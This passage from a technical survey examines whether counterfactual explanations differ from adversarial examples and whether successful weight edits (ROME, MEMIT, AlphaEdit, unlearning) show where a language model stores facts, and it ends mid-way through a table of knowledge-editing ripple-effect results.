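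Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two procedures are formally equivalent but reject both reasons. They point out that Su and colleagues could make a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel, so even the sparsest change may explain nothing. Other researchers had printed adversarial images, photographed them with low-quality cameras and still fooled the classifier, so these inputs can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. The algorithm processes both a salary and the redness of one pixel as numbers in a list, but an applicant understands what a salary is, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone.

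They add that an explanation could use a network's hidden layers if researchers knew what the neurons there represented. In their imagined case, a network labels an image "building" when a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, but would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Such explanations were a distant prospect in 2020, and the 2026 findings that most neurons have one main function make them more practical. But the explanation would depend on the claim that the neuron represents hubcaps, whereas an explanation that uses a person's salary needs no such claim.

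*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different, even though one computation can produce both. If a classifier of handwritten digits is always right, we can still take an image of a 3 and search for the nearest image that it classifies as a 9. The result will be a real 9 that looks rather like the original 3. It is a good counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example, because the classifier hasn't made a mistake.

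Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the nearest input that gets a different output, whatever its true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it only has to lie within some chosen distance of the original. Attackers can tolerate extra distance and sometimes want it, because examples further past the decision boundary (where the model's output changes) often fool other models too.

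A larger change than necessary can make an explanation misleading. Suppose two changes to a loan application would each get it approved, and they differ only in that the larger one also changes the applicant's gender. If the model ignores gender, the larger change would wrongly suggest that gender was part of the reason for the decision. In this case, choosing the smaller change works as defenders of minimality hope, because it leaves out a variable that had no effect on the output.

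Freiesleben's conceptual distinction is right, but the mathematics doesn't capture it, as Browne and Swift argue. Whether an input is misclassified depends on its true label, which is a fact about the world. Someone who has only the model and the edit therefore can't tell whether the edit reveals a sensible reason or a flaw.

Either way, the edit changed something that the model responds to. Researchers disagree about what that is in adversarial examples, as Freiesleben recounts. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that these examples occupy improbable regions that the training data rarely reach. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they alter patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but that people don't use. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a successful attack can reveal a variable that the network learned because it helps predict the right answer.

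Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, measured how similar the two kinds of solution are. Their theory treats the model's score near an input as a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and uses squared straight-line distance. They also put $\lambda$ on the distance term instead of the target term, so a small $\lambda$ now means that hitting the target matters most. For a target score $s$, the counterfactual method then changes the input by

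$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2 + \lambda}\,w$$

DeepFool aims for a score of zero, where the decision changes, and its step is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$. Both changes run along the readout direction $w$. If $s = 0$, subtracting one from the other gives a distance between the two solutions of

$$\frac{\lambda\,|f(x)|}{\|w\|\,(\|w\|^2 + \lambda)}$$

The solutions are therefore closer together for inputs that are already near the decision boundary, and they coincide as $\lambda$ approaches zero. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a positive value of $\lambda$ for an exact match, but their own formula leaves the score short of the target at any positive value.)

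They prove looser upper bounds on the distance, both for DeepFool and for another well-known attack. The bounds held in every case they tried on three datasets, which covered income, bail and credit. Since a loose bound is easy to satisfy, this is only weak evidence of similarity. Comparing which inputs each method changed most is more informative. The rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when an explanation method and an attack belonged to the same family, meaning that both followed the model's gradient or both used a generative model to stay near realistic data. It was lower for pairs from different families, and only 0.63 in one case.

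A method's search procedure therefore seems to have mattered more than whether its inventors meant it to explain or to deceive. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues used straight-line distance throughout, rather than the sparse distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend for explanations, so their results don't show that sparse explanations resemble attacks as closely.

### From explanation to advice

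A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to do next, which is a question about the world. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how a correct counterfactual explanation can give poor advice. In their example, a model grants a loan when

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} \ge \$225{,}000$$

The applicant earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank, for a score of \$200,000. Either \$5,000 more in the bank or \$25,000 more in salary would alone close the gap. The change in the bank balance is the nearest counterfactual when each change is measured relative to the range of that input.

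Now suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary. The balance then follows the equation

$$\text{balance} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U$$

where $U$ stands for everything else that affects it. For this applicant, $U$ is \$25,000 − \$22,500 = \$2,500. A raise of $r$ increases the score by $r$ directly and by $5 \times 0.3r$ through savings, or $2.5r$ in total. A raise of \$10,000 is therefore enough. It brings the salary to \$85,000 and the balance to \$28,000, and the score to exactly \$225,000.

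The figures of \$25,000 and \$10,000 are both right, but they apply to different changes. The salary has to be \$25,000 higher if someone changes it on the application form and leaves the balance as it was. It has to be only \$10,000 higher if the applicant's salary really rises and their savings follow. By the same relative measure, this raise is about half as large as a \$5,000 addition to the balance, but it leads to an input further from the original, so the smallest change to the input is not the smallest action.

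The advice can also fail altogether. If a better-paid job meant moving to an expensive city, and each extra \$1,000 of salary reduced savings by \$200, the two effects on the score would cancel and no raise would secure the loan. Karimi and colleagues describe a similar risk for a farm that moves its rice paddy uphill to improve the yield, because the higher ground is also colder. They prove that changing the inputs named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if those inputs don't affect any others.

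They also compared the two kinds of advice on a German credit dataset. According to the nearest counterfactual, a 32-year-old man could become a good risk by waiting six years. Under their own method, he could do so by waiting one year and borrowing \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 rejected applicants, following the nearest counterfactuals took an average of 39% more effort than following their advice for one type of model and 65% more for another.

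These percentages show how much the causal links can matter, but not that real applicants would have done better. Karimi and colleagues assumed which variables influence which, fitted the equations to the data by linear regression, and compared the effort required within the resulting causal model. They had already proved that their advice could never require more effort in such a model.

### Backtracking

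If an experimenter intervenes to raise an applicant's balance, the applicant's salary stays the same. But if the balance had been higher without an intervention, a higher salary could plausibly be a reason.

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give this second kind of reasoning a formal definition. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every causal law as it is and changes the background conditions instead, preferably by as little as possible. They illustrate the difference with three variables:

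$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z$$

The variables form a chain from $X$ to $Y$ to $Z$, plus a direct link from $X$ to $Z$. Suppose we observe $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. The background conditions must then be $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. What would the other variables have been if $Y$ had been 3?

An intervention replaces the equation for $Y$ with $Y = 3$. This leaves $X$ at 1, so $Z = 1 + 3 - 1 = 3$.

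Backtracking keeps the equation for $Y$, so $U_X + U_Y$ must rise from 2 to 3. If squared changes to the two conditions are weighted equally, the smallest total change splits the increase equally and sets both to 1.5. Then $X = 1.5$ and $Z = 1.5 + 3 - 1 = 3.5$. If changes to $U_X$ are weighted much less than changes to $U_Y$, nearly all of the increase goes into $X$.

| | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
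| Observed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervention on $Y$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, equal costs | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Backtracking, only $U_X$ changes | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Raising $Y$ by 1 raises $Z$ by 1, as the intervention shows. Reading the effect of $Y$ from the backtracking answers would give 1.5 or 2, because they also include the direct influence of $X$ on $Z$. Without that direct link, the two approaches would agree about $Z$ and differ only about $X$.

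A regression would also give 1.5 if the background conditions varied independently and by equal amounts. In that case, for a linear model like this one, the backtracking answer that penalizes changes to each condition equally is the covariance-weighted edit from the previous section, and it has the same weakness as evidence about causes.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a general version of that weakness. If two causal models turn the same background conditions into the same observed values, they give identical backtracking answers, even if their causal arrows differ. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are always equal, $X$ might copy $Y$, $Y$ might copy $X$, or both might copy a common cause, and no backtracking counterfactual could distinguish these cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues see backtracking as a tool for diagnosing how an outcome probably came about, and don't recommend it for telling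 causal structures apart. Psychologists have found that people also tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly not when asked about its effects.

Counterfactual explanations resemble diagnosis, because they leave the model unchanged and identify inputs that would have led to a different output. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) show that they are a special case of backtracking in which the outcome is the model's prediction. They stress that a prediction and the thing it predicts can have different causes. A disease causes symptoms, but a diagnostic model computes its diagnosis from the symptoms. The symptoms that would have changed the diagnosis depend on the model, so they could be quite different from the symptoms the patient would have had without the disease.

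Kladny and colleagues tested backtracking on images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. When they asked for a brighter digit, an intervention raised only the brightness, which produced images unlike those in the dataset, while backtracking also made the strokes thicker. When they asked for a thicker digit, the two methods agreed, because the only cause of thickness in the model is its own background condition. A version trained with the causal arrow reversed gave different answers about thickness, and those answers varied with the choice of distance. Backtracking can therefore produce realistic images, but they are correct only if the causal model is correct.

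### Keeping the input realistic

Many later methods restrict the search to plausible inputs. Some require the new input to lie where the training data are dense, while others search through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic examples. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from feasibility, which concerns what a person can do. A higher credit score is plausible because many people have one, but an applicant can't simply set their own.

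Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, combine closeness of the inputs with closeness of the background conditions behind them. Their method, BRACE, looks for the input $x'$ that gets the desired output and minimises

$$d_X(x, x') + \lambda\, d_U(u, u')$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the background conditions that produce $x$ and $x'$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the nearest counterfactual of Wachter and colleagues, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the backtracking answer of Kladny and colleagues.

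This choice changes the recommendation in the loan example. If both distances are squared and measured in dollars, the recommendation with $\lambda = 0$ is about \$960 more in salary and \$4,810 more in the bank. With a very large $\lambda$, it is \$2,000 more in salary and \$4,600 more in the bank, of which \$600 would follow from the salary. Both differ from the \$10,000 raise because they allow the applicant to add to the balance by other means.

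Fatemi and colleagues designed BRACE partly to save computation. Karimi and colleagues' method may have to consider every possible set of inputs to act on, and the number of sets doubles with each extra input. But BRACE still needs the full causal equations for the inputs, which few banks could supply for their applicants, and it assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

A model can still get a plausible input wrong. One attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues studied uses a generative model to find realistic adversarial examples. They show that this attack has the same objective as a method for finding plausible counterfactual explanations, if both use the same generative model and can change every input feature.

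Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can also make the explanation less informative about the model. Suppose the bank's form also asks how much tax the applicant paid, and the model ignores the answer. The nearest counterfactual under Wachter and colleagues' distance measure would never change the tax, because that would add distance without affecting the decision. But people who earn more usually pay more tax, so a realistic counterfactual with a higher salary would also include a higher tax bill, and the applicant might conclude that the bank considers tax. To find out whether the model uses an input, an experimenter has to change that input alone, even if no real applicant would submit the resulting form.

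## Does a successful edit show where information is stored?

A language model may complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", but its billions of weights aren't labeled, so nobody can look up which ones store that fact. Researchers usually try to locate the fact first and then edit the weights there. If the edit works, they often take that as evidence that they found the right place.

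### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all of its activations.
2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, which usually destroys the answer.
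3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again, but overwrites the representation at one site with its saved clean value.

The tracing effect of a site is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the noised run. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the noised runs. Restoring a single representation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop. Sites at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

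They then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring one MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. This recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

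Individual facts don't always follow this pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped names and showed that the size of the peak also depends on using noise.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. The block has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and ROME changes the second, $W$, which it treats as a memory. The input to $W$ is a key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. The key should identify the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value should carry the subject's properties, including its city.

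Suppose an experimenter wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME takes two steps before it changes any weights. It first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by placing the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations that enter $W$ at the name's last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs $v_*$ at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model keeps treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

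The last step replaces $W$ with a matrix $\hat W$ for which $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Many matrices satisfy this equation, so ROME needs a rule for choosing one. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that $W$ was already the best fit to the old keys and values, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. For the new matrix, setting the derivative of

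$$\tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

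The change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

Because $W$ was already the best fit, the edit worsens the fit by exactly $\|(\hat W - W)K\|^2$, the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys. ROME therefore makes the smallest edit by this measure. It is the same kind of weighted measure as before, with $C^{-1}$ as the matrix $M$, and it penalizes changes more along directions in which the stored keys have large components.

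For example, suppose keys have two coordinates, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. To raise one output by 1 for this key, the shortest edit adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ to a row of $W$, while ROME adds $(0.2, 0.8)$. For a stored key $(1, 0)$, which lies along the heavily used direction, the shortest edit changes the output by 0.5 and ROME's edit changes it by 0.2. The total squared disturbance over all stored keys is 1.25 for the shortest edit and 0.8 for ROME's.

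This calculation doesn't depend on where the model stored the old fact. As long as $C$ is invertible, we can edit $W$ in any layer to return any $v_*$ for $k_*$. However, there may be no $v_*$ at a given layer that makes the later layers produce "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows how the later layers respond to a new vector, but not what $W$ stored before.

ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled to test it. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, it still gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After one layer was fine-tuned (trained further on the new fact) instead, that figure was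 only 40.4%.

Edits generalised best at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to the strongest tracing effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. But they also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at layer 18 can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

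### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write this approach for a single matrix as

$$\min_\Delta\; \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold those to preserve. The new facts are no longer an exact constraint, so the solution trades errors on new facts against errors on old ones:

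$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

AlphaEdit, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, avoids this trade-off by allowing changes only along directions that the preserved keys hardly use. It finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues close to zero and builds the matrix $P$ that projects onto them. It then applies only changes of the form $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0$ is approximately zero,

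$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

and the preserved keys keep their values however large the edit is. In practice, $K_0$ comes from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.

After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. However, AlphaEdit lowered the score on similar subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%, so preserving the sampled keys did not protect every related fact. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main results at this scale. With further editing, performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. None of these scores measures whether the logical consequences of an edited fact also change.

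### Editing where tracing finds nothing

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all require the layers to be chosen in a separate step, and their designers relied on causal tracing to choose them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can agree even when the results for individual facts do not.

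Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. They traced each fact by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

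At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits inside that range could still change them. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

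The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because much of the explained variance probably comes from the last layer's failure. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But success at nearly every layer is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use edit success to locate a fact. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, another localisation method, and measures of success based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

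Perhaps tracing predicts the success of some other kind of edit. To find out, Hase and colleagues changed the task in four ways, shown here for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (original) | normal | make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | normal | make the answer from the noised run more likely |
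| Fact Erasure | normal | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | normal | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | noised | make "Spain" more likely |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how much any weight could change. Causal tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

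The relationship was strongest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it was small but statistically significant ($p < 10^{-4}$). Fact Forcing is the task most like tracing, because both start with a noised subject and try to restore the right answer. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Editing random attention heads

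Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with edits to activations. They started with inference-time intervention, an existing method for making a model answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output in the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones.

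Wang and Veitch applied this method to 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B and scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The edits worked much better than the same kind of edit at 16 random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Many of the edits at random heads had no noticeable effect.

The method uses the same activations to select the heads and to compute the edits, so a head with a poor probe is also likely to get a poor edit. The random heads may have failed only because their edits were bad, so their failure doesn't establish that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

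To separate these explanations, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. For a chosen head $h$, the edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\, b_h$$

to the head's output, where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. At the 16 selected heads, these optimised edits worked about as well as tuning the whole model, which Wang and Veitch did by training a low-rank change to the attention output weights in every layer. Optimised edits at random heads often worked just as well.

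They then tried 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched tuning the whole model, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The edits were somewhat less local than "single-head" suggests, because $a$ can use information from every head in the layer even when the edit changes only one head's output. But edits to the selected heads could use the same information, so this doesn't explain why random heads did equally well.

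The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, although they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

### Storing and overriding

Edits can succeed in many places because a model's answer depends on many layers. An edit can override a stored fact without changing the weights that store it.

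Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's logit for "Paris" minus its logit for "Seattle" is the sum of one contribution from each layer. Layer 17 stores the fact and contributes −4, and the other layers contribute nothing, so the model answers "Seattle". An experimenter could overwrite the fact by changing layer 17's contribution to +3, or leave layer 17 unchanged and make either layer 6 or layer 25 contribute +7. In all three cases the total is +3 and the model answers "Paris", but only the first edit removes the stored fact. In a real network, an edit before layer 17 could also change the key that layer 17 receives, so that it retrieves a different value from the same weights.

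Hase and colleagues propose overriding as an explanation of their results: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They would find this surprising, because reordering a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly. They leave the hypothesis for others to test.

They also defend causal tracing. Tracing is used to find which representations carry a fact during a normal run, and editing to find where a change would best alter the model's answer. These locations can differ without either method being wrong. Tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, which turned out to be the best token for ROME to edit on average.

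This is a good defence of tracing, but accepting it means giving up the original argument for using edits to confirm tracing's results. If the two methods answer different questions, a successful edit is no longer evidence that tracing found the right place, as Hase and colleagues point out. Tracing doesn't directly show where a fact is stored either, because a restored representation contains everything that earlier layers computed and so can carry a fact that other weights supplied.

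Researchers still use tracing results to decide where to edit. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities and found that disabling MLP blocks reduced the measured effects more than disabling attention did. It concludes that MLP blocks are the main store of facts about entities and gives this as a reason to edit them.

### Facts planted in known weights

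Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so researchers can't check whether a localisation method has found the right place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They studied unlearning, the attempt to remove specific information from a trained model.

They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They trained all of a model's weights on 90% of these, then trained it on the remaining 10% while updating only a randomly chosen tenth of the value vectors, which are the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. This confined whatever the model learned from the last 10% to known weights. Finally, they tried to make the model forget that material by updating either the same value vectors or a different random tenth.

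The true location gave no clear advantage. Across two models and four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting and retaining was about the same for both sets of weights, with every $p$-value above 0.3. Lee and colleagues also trained each set to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never been trained on the forgotten material, and the wrong set did this about as well as the right one. With five random seeds per comparison, they could have missed a small advantage, but they found no sign of a large one.

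This result also affects how to interpret the random heads. Wang and Veitch present their experiment as a case where localisation clearly fails, and they suggest that truthfulness may not be localisable at all. In Lee and colleagues' models, however, the information had a definite location, and edits elsewhere still worked equally well. The success of an edit is therefore poor evidence about where information is stored, and equal success at random sites doesn't show that the information is spread out.

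Location may matter more if the aim is to remove information permanently. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of made-up people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and allowed training on each group's details to update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. After making the models unlearn the details of three groups, they measured how well the change in each weight distinguished those that held the details from the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

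For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although the model's answers suggested it had forgotten the addresses. AlphaEdit was no more precise. A method given the true location scored 0.915.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details by training the models on other people's details and prompting them repeatedly. The method with the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The method with the true location also used a different training objective from the others, so its advantage on email addresses may not come from location alone.

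These results can be consistent with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured how well a model forgot information but did not try to restore it. Overriding information may be enough to change a model's answers, while removing it permanently may require changing the weights that hold it. Trying to restore the forgotten information in both versions of Lee and colleagues' models would test this.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports the same distinction in two open models that acquired their knowledge through ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the weight vectors that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed their effects when the model ran. Ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks meant to recover it.

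*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses ablation, here to locate whole capabilities in particular attention heads. Ablation tests whether a model depends on a component, not whether someone can use that component to change the answer.

### Localisation that improved editing

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply to Hase and colleagues that localisation can help if it finds the right mechanism. Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour components that turn an already retrieved fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. If an edit changes only how the model produces its answer, another kind of question may still bring out the old fact.

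Guo and colleagues searched for the lookup stage in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about athletes' sports, they trained probes on each layer and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, where answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP blocks that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen blocks and compared the results with edits to the same number of weights chosen by tracing or at random, and with edits to the whole model.

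The lookup edits lasted better. Guo and colleagues assigned new sports to a set of athletes, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used for the editing. Models with lookup edits chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited using the other localisation methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

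After the tracing-based edits, probes could still recover the athletes' original sports from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy, even though the models now answered with the new ones. This is what one would expect from an edit that overrides a fact without removing it. The probe results are not fully independent evidence for the lookup edits, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this weakness.

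The size of the benefit depended on the task. When they changed the sport of every athlete who played basketball, for example, most localisation methods performed about equally well, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. The methods differed on the retraining test only when the edits targeted selected athletes. On CounterFact, retraining did not restore the old facts, whichever weights they had edited.

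## Do the consequences follow when one fact is edited?

Suppose ROME edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. If the model fully incorporated the change, it would also place the building in France and still name the same architect. Any change that editing one fact causes in other answers is called a ripple effect, whether or not it is desirable.

Ripple effects can test whether an edit reached a causal variable. If the model works out the country from the city, and the edit changed the city, the country has to change too. If the edit only made the word "Paris" more likely after certain prompts, the country can stay the same. The adding network passed this kind of test when replacing its intermediate sum changed its output to 14.

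That test came with a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer. Researchers usually base ripple tests on how facts are related in the world instead. A landmark's city determines its country, so they assume that the model computes the country from the city. But a model could have memorised the two facts separately, from different sentences, and an edit could then change its city variable perfectly without changing the country. A correct ripple is therefore good evidence that an edit changed something the model uses to infer other facts, but a missing ripple may show only how the model stores its knowledge.

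### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six kinds of test. The paper illustrates all six with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
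| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | now includes Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | now includes Nicholas |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas? | still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | same as before |

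Preservation and relation specificity test isolation. The other four test whether the change spreads as far as it should.

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits to facts from Wikidata, a public database. Half add facts that were new to Wikidata at the time. The other half replace a true answer with a random one of the same type. Of these, 1,000 change randomly chosen facts and 1,000 change facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

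Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the last of which trains a second network to turn gradients into local weight changes. They edited models ranging from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Nearly all the edits carried over to other names for the same subject, but the models did much worse on the other tests. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for the random facts and 5.5% for the popular ones. Popular subjects have more related facts, so an edit to one has more to update.

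Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, beat ROME on average by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For logical generalisation on popular facts, LLaMA scored 22.0% with ROME and 57.2% with the fact in the prompt.

LLaMA could derive many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, so where those consequences were missing after the edit, the edit must have failed to engage an ability that the model had. The comparison is an imperfect control, because a model may use different mechanisms to read a fact in its prompt than to recall one.

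When an edit failed to correct an answer that depended on the edited fact, it usually still changed that answer. In a sample of 200 such failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in 20.5% of cases, gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%.

### Chains of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains, using questions that link two to four facts, up to four of which are edited. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. The dataset includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall each unedited fact individually.

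| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chained question right | Chained question right, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
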